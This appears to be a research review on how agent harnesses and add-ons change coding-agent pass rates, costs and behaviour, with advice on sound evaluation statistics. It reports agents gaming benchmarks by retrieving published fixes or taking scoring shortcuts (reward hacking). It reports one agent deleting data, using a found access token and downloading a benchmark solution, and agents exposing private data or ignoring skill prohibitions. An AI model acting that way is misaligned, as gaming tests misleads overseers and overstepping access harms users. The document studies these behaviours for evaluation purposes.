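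So swapping one mature harness for another usually changes the pass rate by a few points at most, whether the tasks are private or public, short or long. This is evidence against the strongest form of the third view, that ability belongs wholly to a model and its harness together. If that were true, giving a model a different prompt, set of tools and loop should change what it can do much more often. Gundlach and colleagues found larger harness effects on the HAL leaderboard, but many of its harnesses were built for one benchmark, including CORE-Agent, in which Opus 4.5 scored 36 points lower than in Claude Code.

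Changing the model usually affects the score more than changing the harness. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent on chains of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had already written. Opus 4.8 completed 39.2% of the chains and Opus 5.5 completed 66.7%. This range depends on which models the researchers include, and including a few very poor harnesses would widen the range for harnesses too.

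In the same experiment, one change to the surrounding software did help. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that verification had failed and let it attempt one repair. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. The message was based on hidden tests, so it gave the agent information it had not found itself. A change of harness mostly rearranges the prompt and tools, which adds no such information.

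### Why the gaps are wider on SkillsBench

Cheng and colleagues found much wider gaps on SkillsBench tasks. Without skills, GPT-5.5 solved 42% of the tasks in Codex and 24% in OpenCode. Over three runs of 87 tasks, an 18-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

The tasks can't be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues ran SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 without skills solved 46.8% of tasks in Codex and 51.5% in OpenHands, and Opus 4.7's scores in Claude Code and OpenHands were within a point of each other. The widest gaps in Cheng and colleagues' results come from particular pairings, such as GPT-5.5 in OpenCode and Qwen in Codex, where Qwen solved only 2.3%. Something probably went wrong in those pairings, as it did when OpenCode stopped at Qwen3.8-27B's unfinished responses.

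A poor pairing of model and harness may still lower scores more on these tasks. Most give credit only if the agent produces every required file correctly, so one mistake late in the job can lose the whole task. In *Harness-Bench*, the share of tasks GLM-5.3 completed in full varied by 13.5 points across harnesses, while its average score with partial credit varied by 8.5. Pass rates on SkillsBench also start low, which leaves more room for differences than on a benchmark where agents score 95%. Developers commonly test their coding harnesses on repository repair, so they are more likely to have found and fixed bad pairings there than on tasks in natural science or finance. No experiment has separated these causes.

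### What a harness does to cost

Harnesses often differ more in cost than in pass rate. The table gives Liu and Han's average cost per attempt at a hard task, in dollars for Opus 5.5 and in yuan for the rest.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 3.2 |
| HY4-Preview | 2.86 | 4.13 | 2.41 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
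| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

Each harness is the most expensive with at least one model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the cost ratio rose to 4.0 in the second run, and the extra spending did not detectably increase the number of tasks solved.

The cost depends on how much fixed text the harness sends with each request, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The system prompt and tool definitions take 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took about the same number of steps, so Claude Code's longer requests made it more expensive. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104. Because the growing history was resent at every step, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having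 the shortest prompt.

The cost also depends on how much of the resent text the provider can read from its cache at a discount. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the provider read a different share of the text from its cache.

Cached text also makes costs easy to miscalculate, because some software kits include it in the input token count and others report it separately. Arjmandi's system counted cached tokens twice for deepagents, so a run with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them read from or written to the cache, appeared as 1,950. After correction, a solved task cost 1.2 times as much in deepagents as in OpenAI's harness, rather than 1.8 times. With Opus 4.8, it cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's harness. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage records,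 so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness incurred the missing cost.

The largest difference that Vats and Golev report may have a similar cause. By their count, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with only slightly more turns. But their figures for Goose with Qwen work out at about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn. That seems too few for a system prompt, a task description and a conversation history that the harness has to resend each turn. The OpenCode total includes cached text, while Goose reports only a single total, which probably leaves out most of the resent text. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in accounting may contribute, though they consider the 40-fold ratio robust.

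### Whether the harness matters less as models improve

Developers release new versions of their harnesses up to 18 times a week. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. They ran each release twice on the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The pass rate did not improve significantly from the earliest release to the latest, but token use nearly doubled.

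This is good evidence that harness development can add cost without improving bug fixing, but it doesn't show that harnesses matter less to stronger models, because the model never changed. Later releases made more tool calls, so the ten-minute limit per task may have lowered their scores. New features may also help with work other than bug fixing.

Comparisons across models give more direct evidence that the harness matters more for weaker models. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, GLM 5.1's scores spanned 10 points across harnesses, while those of the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash spanned at least 24. Among the three models Dan and colleagues tested, only the weakest, Inkling, lost much in any harness. Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern within the Nemotron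 family, where file tools helped the smallest model most and slightly hurt the largest.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in Liu and Han's comparison, ran in each harness through Anthropic's own interface, which should have favoured Claude Code. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 of the easier tasks, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 93.4% in OpenCode, so Claude Code may have a small advantage of up to 4 points on those tasks.

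Liu and Han also changed Claude Code itself, using the slightly older Opus 5. The unmodified version solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. Without file-editing tools it solved 36 and 37, and without a shell it solved 34. A release of Claude Code from a year earlier also solved 34. It cost less than half as much to run, largely because it did not turn on the model's extended reasoning by default. A year of work on Claude Code therefore made little or no difference to what this model could solve.

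The harness's effect appears to fade partly because the same improvement in the odds of success adds fewer percentage points to a high score. Suppose a better harness multiplies those odds by 1.5. A model that solves 50% of tasks would then solve 60%, while one that solves 95% would solve 96.6%. On the hard tasks, where Opus 5.5 solved about 80%, the same harness would add nearly 6 points, or between two and three tasks, which is too few to distinguish from chance in one or two runs. The evidence shows that choosing between good harnesses now makes little difference to a strong model's pass rate on these benchmarks, but not that the harness would make little difference on work the model finds difficult.

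The results also depend on how strictly one counts success. In *Harness-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of the ten models, and that score varied little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points. Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose the best harness for each model and tested those choices on the rest. This raised the share completed in full by about 2.6 points compared with using one harness for every model, but left the average score almost unchanged.

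The harness can still matter a great deal when the context window is small. Lewis limited a small model to 20,480 tokens, about a tenth of the window in Anthropic's sample session, and to 480 seconds per attempt. Managing the context better raised the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks the model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same change also helped three other models without any retuning. With a large window, the two versions of the harness performed about equally on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

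In a window that small, Claude Code's standing text would take up four fifths of the space. Most users of commercial models never face this limit, but people who run models on their own hardware may, and a long enough job will fill any window. When the window fills, better handling of the history helps finish only some of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its 131,000-token window on 11 of the 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which can't shorten the conversation. Claude Code and OpenCode can, but with the same model they solved only 3 of those 11 tasks between them.

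## Whether add-ons change how a model behaves

A pass rate measures the share of tasks an agent completes, but not how it completes them. Two agents may fix the same bug, one by working out the cause and the other by copying a published fix. An add-on can change a model's tendency, which is how often it does one thing when it could have done another, without changing its ability.

### Looking up the answer

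Many coding benchmarks use bugs whose fixes are already public, so an agent with web access can often find the answer. In Liu and Han's early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the fix 71% of the time, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445 trials. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

Liu and Han then blocked web access at the network instead of banning it in the prompt. If the Claude models had also been given the prompt with the ban, their low rate may only show that they followed the rule, and they might have looked without it.

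In a different test, a Claude model did look up fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's audit of 731 Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, mostly from the web and sometimes from later commits left in the project's history. Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all web access.

| Model | Open environment (%) | Sealed environment (%) |
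|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7 | 54.0 |

Opus 4.6 lost less than a point from the same change. Out of every 100 tasks, Opus 4.8 solved about 55 by retrieving the fix and 32 by itself. In the sealed environment it solved 73, so it probably retrieved the fix for about 41 tasks that it could have solved without help.

Both instructions and access affect how a model behaves. Jain mentions in a footnote that attempts to find the answer increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

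In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found successful cheating of this kind in only 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs, though it called this a lower bound. By July 2026, *SWE Atlas*, Scale Labs' set of benchmarks for coding agents, needed a new version of its test-writing tasks because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up fixes.

The trend has since reversed for some models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents had passed tasks on SWE-bench Pro. In Claude Code, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% with Opus 4.7 to 73% with Fable 5, then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1. In SWE-agent, the share was 68% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% with its GPT-6 Astra.

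Part of the fall could come from how the rate is calculated, because a model that stops copying answers may fail those tasks, and failed tasks are not counted. But on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rates were still 67% and 11%. The new models may also have had fewer chances to copy, because Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the web and the project's history.

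Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, ran models in one shared harness with no network and no trace of the answer on the machine. Nearly every model still searched for the answer in some runs, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui defines such searching broadly, including some searches of installed software that an engineer might make for ordinary reasons.

Testers can also accidentally leave agents a way to cheat. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an agent that deleted the data it was supposed to recover, found an access token in the test environment, and then downloaded the benchmark's solution. In the same audit, an automated judge flagged 24 of the 500 passing runs (4.8%) as reward hacking, meaning the agent earned the score without doing the intended task.

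Looking up a fix isn't always misconduct. A developer would usually be glad if the agent found an existing fix for a bug. The same search makes a benchmark score misleading only because the benchmark is supposed to measure whether the agent can work out the fix itself.

### What METR noticed in two commercial harnesses

Claude Code and Codex made no detectable difference to the time horizons METR measured, but METR's staff noticed odd behavior in the transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report that offered further help, such as committing the changes to git, although no user was there to reply.

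In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and recognised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution instead of trying another approach. On a task that limited how many times it could query a function, it several times used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results.

METR suggests that GPT-5 may behave oddly in Codex when there is no dialogue with a user, and that Opus 4.5 may tend not to reopen items it has ticked off a list. Both harnesses prompt the model to use to-do lists on long tasks, so the problem with ticked-off items could come from the model and the harness together. These are impressions from reading transcripts, and METR does not report how often the same behavior occurs in its own harnesses.

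### Safety scores and the format of the question

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the answers that six models each gave directly and through three simple harnesses. It scored 60,112 answers to questions that tested for bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinion to please them).

Two of the three harnesses, a plain tool loop and a set-up with a second instance of the model as critic, each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. That is within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call and combines the results.

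However, most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them up usually left the parts without the answer options. Gringras used 200 questions on bias and truthfulness to test a version that restored the options.

| Model | Safe answers, asked directly | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
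| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models, so much of the apparent harm from this harness came from changing the question.

Question format has a large effect even without a harness that splits questions. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form, and scores on the other two safety tests differed by about 5 points. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so the difference in marking may explain part of these gaps.

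Format doesn't explain all of the effects. The critic had instructions to look for unsafe or biased replies. Adding it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions about a short passage that contained the answer. When the passage left the answer open, the share of correct "unknown" replies rose slightly. In another test, strongly worded instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The added text was the same for both, so the size of the effect depended on the model.

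Averages can hide such differences. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better.

### Harmful actions in coding work

The models Gringras tested answered questions and did no programming. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 212 tasks in which the agent could cause a specific harm, such as exposing private data or deleting protected files. Programs checked whether the harm had occurred.

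Each risky task had a harmless twin that required much the same work. An agent's result on a risky task counted only if the agent had completed the twin in all four attempts. Without this rule, an agent that couldn't do the job might look safe because it never got far enough to cause harm.

For five of the eleven models, the table gives the percentage of counted tasks on which an agent caused harm at least once in four runs.

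| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | – | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | – | 56.5 | 57.4 |

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a harness changing a model's tendency to cause harm without changing its ability to complete tasks. It completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks in both mini-SWE-agent and Codex, but caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in one and 77.0% in the other. A task counts as harmful if any of its four runs causes harm, so these rates are higher than the risk in a single run. If every task carried the same risk, the single-run figures would be about 8% and 31%.

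GLM-5.3 is also an exception. For the other ten models, the best and worst harnesses were 6 to 15 points apart. The choice of model mattered more. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 19.8% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 68.4%, though both completed over 95% of the twins.

Feng and colleagues suspect that instructions to persist are part of the explanation. Codex's system prompt tells the agent to keep going until it has fully resolved the request, while mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one task, the user asked for a change that would let anyone download internal support files. Kimi K3 wrote in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but then cited the harness's instruction to work autonomously and published the files. In another run in the same harness, the model interpreted the instruction as being about completing tasks, not ignoring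 safety, and stopped.

The instruction clearly affected the decision, but it can't fully explain the differences between harnesses. Qwen3.8-Max did more harm in Claude Code than in Codex, and Kimi K3's rate in Codex was only 4 to 7 points above its rates elsewhere. Feng and colleagues didn't run Codex without the instruction, which would have tested its effect directly. They also turned off the approval steps in Claude Code and Codex, so the results don't show how those products behave with stricter settings.

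### Gaming a score

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found much less effect from the harness. The agents built programs to make predictions from tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on the public test but was useless on new data, and agents took it in 57.1% of runs.

The researchers then moved two models from their developers' harnesses to OpenCode. GPT-5.4's reward-hacking rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant. With about a hundred paired runs per model, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points, but it would probably have detected one as large as GLM-5.3's.

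A written rule had more effect on one of these models, GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8% when the prompt warned against such shortcuts. Sonnet 4.6's rate fell by 8.9 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3, while the average for all seven agents fell by 6.2 points to 54.0%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found that telling models to obey the rules of text games reduced cheating but didn't end it.

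One sentence in an instruction file may greatly improve one model's behavior and have no effect on another's. Six of the seven agents named the shortcut or questioned the method in the transcripts of most of their cheating runs, so cheating doesn't imply that a model failed to notice the shortcut.

### Whether agents respect a skill's limits

Skills often contain rules of conduct as well as advice, such as a requirement to ask before deleting anything. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents follow both, using 79 real skills and 177 tasks. It scored agents separately on opening the skill, following its required steps and avoiding what it forbids. It scored only steps and prohibitions that an agent would be unlikely to guess from the task alone.

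Eight models ran in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Even in runs where the model opened the skill, no configuration scored above 64% on required steps or 73% on prohibitions. The best-performing model differed between the harnesses. GPT-5.5 opened the skill about 97% of the time in both harnesses, but then followed 62.5% of the steps in Claude Code and 49.0% in Codex.

If reading a prohibition makes an agent obey it, the score for prohibitions should be higher in runs where the agent opened the skill. Four models opened the skill in fewer than half of their Claude Code runs, which allows a rough check.

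| Model | Steps followed, all runs (%) | Steps followed, skill opened (%) | Prohibitions respected, all runs (%) | Prohibitions respected, skill opened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9 | 58.8 | 65.8 | 69.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.5 | 63.8 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 44.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 47.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |

In runs where agents opened the skill, they completed many more of the required steps but were not consistently better at avoiding what it forbids. The runs covered different tasks, and agents may be likely to take some forbidden shortcuts only after starting the procedure. Still, the figures give little reason to rely on a skill's text rather than a hook to prevent an action.

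Agents also need to ignore a skill when it doesn't apply. Han, Xu and colleagues gave six models 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't require its procedure. The models that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to be worse at ignoring them on these tasks. With only six models this is weak evidence, but it suggests that training a model to use skills more readily could also lead it to use them when they don't apply.

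### Who is responsible for the conduct

Terminal-Bench's leaderboard accepts agents built by other companies, so it needs a rule for deciding whether the model or the company is at fault. If the model exploits a loophole, such as finding a solution online, that attempt scores zero. Terminal-Bench removes the whole entry if the company altered the test or gave its agent information about specific tasks.

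One agent submitted to Terminal-Bench began by writing an AGENTS.md file, and in several attempts it downloaded the solution and put it in the file. Terminal-Bench scored those attempts as zero, its penalty for misconduct by the model. This seems reasonable if the company that submitted the agent had only told it to prepare a briefing for itself. If the company had written the solutions into the file, the model would have read the same text, but the company would have been to blame.

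When nobody knows what an add-on's author intended, researchers can vary each part of the system separately and see which change affects the behavior. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 gamed their scores at similar rates in two harnesses, which suggests that the models were the cause. GLM-5.3's high rate of harm in Codex is better attributed to the combination of model and harness, because the model did far less harm in other harnesses and Codex had no comparable effect on other models. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a milder example of such a combined effect. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users verify its answers from 0.42 to 2.00 but left GPT-4o's at 0.33.

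Skills from third parties can contain unsafe instructions or programs. *SkillScope* (2026) adds that even a legitimate skill may read more data or run more commands than the user's task requires. A skill's author is responsible for its instructions, but whether an agent follows harmful ones also depends on the model. Feng and colleagues included tasks in which the harmful instruction came from files, documentation or a program's output instead of the user. On these, Opus 4.8's rate of harm was 40.4 points lower than Opus 4.6's.

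A skill's author may also share the blame when its safety rule is vague. *No Attack Required* (2026) points out that such rules are ordinary prose, which different agents, or the same agent on different occasions, may interpret differently. Kimi K3, for example, interpreted the instruction to work autonomously in two different ways. A harness developer who writes "keep going" without saying when to stop leaves that decision to the model, and both share responsibility if the model decides badly.

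## How to evaluate a model that works through add-ons

The right harness and add-ons for a test depend on whether it is meant to compare models, predict how a product will perform, or find the most that anyone could get a model to do. A result that is accurate for one of these purposes can be badly wrong for another.

### Choosing a set-up to fit the purpose

To compare models, a tester should run them all in the same harness, with the same tools, add-ons and limits. The tester should then repeat the comparison in one or two other harnesses, because the ranking can change with the harness. A ranking that stays the same is stronger evidence of a difference between the models themselves.

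A tester who wants to know how a product performs for its users should test it with the harness, add-ons and permission settings they have, on work like theirs. To find the most a model can do, the tester should try several strong set-ups and take the best result. Gundlach and colleagues give leaderboard designers much the same advice.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) shows how far these answers can differ. Five models answered questions from GAIA, the test for general assistants, in three harnesses. One was ReAct, a plain agent loop. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. Each model had three attempts at each question. The table gives rounded results for three of the models on the 86 harder questions, excluding attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface.

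| Model | ReAct (%) | Best of the three harnesses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 84 |

Opus 4.7 scores 20 points below GPT-5.5 in ReAct. That score greatly understates what Opus 4.7 can do, because in its best harness it does about as well as the other two models. The differences in the right-hand column are small enough to be due to chance. Neither column predicts how a product built on one of these models would perform in its own harness.

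An evaluator who tests a model only in a product can also underestimate what the model can do. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own harness and under an hour in Codex, the product OpenAI had built it for. The Codex figure was preliminary and came from a slightly different set of tasks. A safety evaluator who had tested only in Codex would have put the model's limit at less than half the figure from METR's harness. A manager who used the harness figure to predict how long Codex could work alone would have expected too much.

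The best of several scores tends to be too high, because it is partly due to luck. Liu and Han cite a study in which repeated runs of one configuration on SWE-bench Verified had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. If five set-ups are equally good and their scores vary by that much, the best score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. The tester can correct for this by running the winner again, or by choosing it on some tasks and scoring it on others.

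The bias is much larger if evaluators pick the best agent separately for each task. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as any real agent had. It was about 10 hours, and METR did not think anyone could build an agent that would perform close to that level with only one attempt per task.

### Measuring the effect of one add-on

To find out whether a skill improves its agent, a team should run every task with and without the skill, starting each run in a fresh container with the same version of the project. Nothing may carry over from earlier runs, including notes the agent saved. The model, harness version, reasoning setting, and time and token limits must also stay the same.

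Settings that look minor can affect a score as much as the add-on does. With Qwen3.6-35B, Liu and Han found that turning off the model's reasoning lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but raised it by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Some providers also update a model without changing its name, so the team should alternate runs with and without the skill instead of finishing one set of runs a month before the other.

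In Starace's largest result, Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in the planner-actor-rater harness than in ReAct. But ReAct had a different tool for using the web and no text editor, as Starace acknowledges. Opus 4.7 gained nearly as much from the other planning harness, which had the same tools as planner-actor-rater. The tools may therefore account for much of the 28 points, but the experiment can't show how much because it changed the harness and the tools together.

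The team should also run the agent twice without the skill to see how much its results vary when nothing has changed. Liu and Han gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 150 data-analysis tasks in three harnesses, then repeated the whole experiment.

| Harness | First run (%) | Second run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| OpenCode | 71.3 | 75.3 |

Claude Code came first in one run and last in the other. A team that stopped after the first run might have reported a small advantage for Claude Code that did not exist.

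Evaluators need to decide whether to allow network access. Agents may use it to look up published solutions, but blocking it can break the software under test. OpenCode's search tools download a program the first time an agent uses them, so Liu and Han had to install it in advance for their offline runs. An MCP server that reaches an outside service can't work offline, so the team can allow connections to that service alone and check the logs for any others. For a test of a finished product, it makes more sense to leave the network on and use private tasks, which have no published solutions.

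An installed skill may never reach the model, and a tool server may refuse every call because of a wrong password. The run's record should show whether the add-on loaded, whether the agent used it, and whether it worked. Runs in which the agent ignored the skill still belong in the main result. Without them, the evaluation would compare results on the tasks where the agent chose to open the skill with no-skill results on all the tasks, and the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.

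It is useful to measure both the effect of installing the skill and the effect of its content. The first is measured across all runs, whether or not the agent opens the skill file. The team can measure the second by putting the whole text into the prompt each time. Suppose the content adds 10 points and the agent opens the file in half its runs, regardless of the task. Installing the skill then adds only about 5 points. Improving the skill's description so that the agent opens the file more often might then help more than improving the instructions.

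### Errors and cost

Some runs fail because the agent did badly and others because a server went down. Liu and Han leave out runs lost to faults in the testing equipment. They score runs that reach a time, step or output limit like any other run, because working within limits is part of the agent's job. Most of the runs that reach a limit fail.

Whether an evaluation excludes runs stopped by a software fault or counts them as failures can greatly change its result. For much of Starace's experiment, a fault in how Anthropic's software handled web pages stopped runs with Claude models, mostly in the two planning harnesses. With those runs counted as failures, Opus 4.7's scores differed between harnesses by 14 points on the harder questions and 13 points on the easier ones. Excluding them widened the gap to 28 points on the harder questions and narrowed it to 3 on the easier ones.

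Starace reports results both with and without the runs that failed because of a fault at Anthropic. This is the right practice because neither result is clearly correct. Counting those runs as failures penalizes the harness for a fault it didn't cause, but leaving them out may remove the questions that needed a difficult web page. A fault in the add-on itself, such as a script that crashes, should count against the add-on.

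When a scoring error is found, it is safer to fix the scoring program and apply it to every run in both conditions than to rescore only the runs where it was found. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a check on tasks where the commercial harnesses had done much worse than METR's own. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. This was a sensible way to find broken connections between a harness and the test, but looking for mistakes only where one side lost tends to produce corrections that favour that side.

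Evaluations should report cost separately, alongside the pass rate. Over two runs of the 45 hard tasks with GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36. Liu and Han put the average cost of each solved task at 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code's total bill was about 127 yuan higher, so its five additional successes, which may have been due to chance, cost about 25 yuan each.

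Costs calculated from token counts and list prices also don't always match the bill. Starace notes that a provider may charge for requests that end in an error, and that the usage records omit some searches. With Sonnet 4.6 in the planner-actor-rater harness, each correct answer to a harder question cost $1.20 including the faulty runs and $0.97 excluding them.

### Reading the paired results

Two pass rates don't contain all the information in a paired experiment. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 tasks once with a skill and once without it, solving 68 with the skill and 60 without. The table shows two sets of results that would both produce those totals.

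| Outcome | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in both runs | 56 | 59 |
| Solved only with the skill | 12 | 9 |
| Solved only without the skill | 4 | 1 |
| Solved in neither run | 28 | 31 |

Only tasks with different outcomes in the two runs help to decide whether the skill raised or lowered the pass rate. There are 16 such tasks for skill A and 10 for skill B. If a skill had no effect, each of these tasks would be as likely to pass only with the skill as only without it. McNemar's exact test, which Liu and Han use for single runs, gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

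For skill A, 16 tosses can come out in 2^16 = 65,536 ways. In 2,517 of them at least 12 tosses are heads, and in another 2,517 at least 12 are tails:

p = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.077.

For skill B, the split is nine to one:

p = 2 × 11 / 1,024 ≈ 0.021.

The 8-point gain is significant at the usual 5% level for skill B but not for skill A. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 68 out of 100 with 60 out of 100 would give a p-value of about 0.24 for both skills, so it would miss the effect of skill B.

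Skill A may still be useful. The best estimate of its effect is a gain of 8 points, but the team needs more tasks to find out whether the gain is real. The four tasks that the agent solved only without the skill are also worth reading. The failures with the skill may be due to chance, or they may all come from the same bad template, which the skill's author could correct.

When each condition has several runs, Liu and Han average the results for each task before comparing the averages across tasks. Three runs of 100 tasks don't provide 300 independent results, because an agent that finds a task easy will probably solve it all three times. Repeating runs makes the result for these 100 tasks more precise, but finding out whether the skill helps with other tasks requires testing more tasks.

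### How many tasks are enough

The same reasoning explains why small benchmarks miss even large effects. A paired test needs at least six tasks on which the two setups get different outcomes to reach the 5% level, and if there are exactly six, all must favour the same setup. The chance of that happening by luck is 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 3%. With five such tasks, the chance is about 6%, which is not significant.

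On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, two runs typically disagree on about six. A 13-point difference is also about six tasks, so every disagreement would have to go the same way. Many experiments would by chance produce five or fewer disagreements, too few for the test to detect any difference. Liu and Han calculate that they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 45 tasks and this rate of disagreement, even the largest possible difference would be detected less than four times in five.

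A comparison of two runs on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 percentage points four times in five. If only one of the two runs solved the task in 13% of cases, that would be about 58 tasks. With a 5-point lead, one run would solve about 22 more of those tasks than the other, for example 40 against 18, which is unlikely to be luck.

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks, or about 1,800. SWE-bench Verified has only 500, so a single pair of runs on it can't reliably confirm a gain of 2 or 3 points from a new skill. Repeated runs help because averaging them reduces the variation that comes from chance within each task.

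The team should also decide beforehand the smallest difference it cares about, then check whether the interval rules out anything larger. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on the larger task set in each of two harnesses, and could rule out a difference of more than 3.2 points between them. That is useful to someone who would switch harnesses only for a 5-point gain, but it doesn't help if a 1-point gain would be enough.

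### Measured scores as lower bounds

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities ask for the most a model could do, because an attacker can choose the set-up. Write a(m, s) for the average score that model m would achieve with set-up s over many runs. If evaluators test a set of set-ups T, and S contains every set-up that anyone could build, then

max over T of a(m, s) ≤ max over S of a(m, s).

Adding another set-up to T can raise the left side but cannot lower it. A success therefore shows that the model can do the task with some set-up, but a model that fails with every set-up tested might still succeed with another. Starace reports that METR's original paper on time horizons accordingly treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds. METR's researchers had spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting harnesses to two of the models, and less on the others, so some of the bounds were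 probably looser than others.

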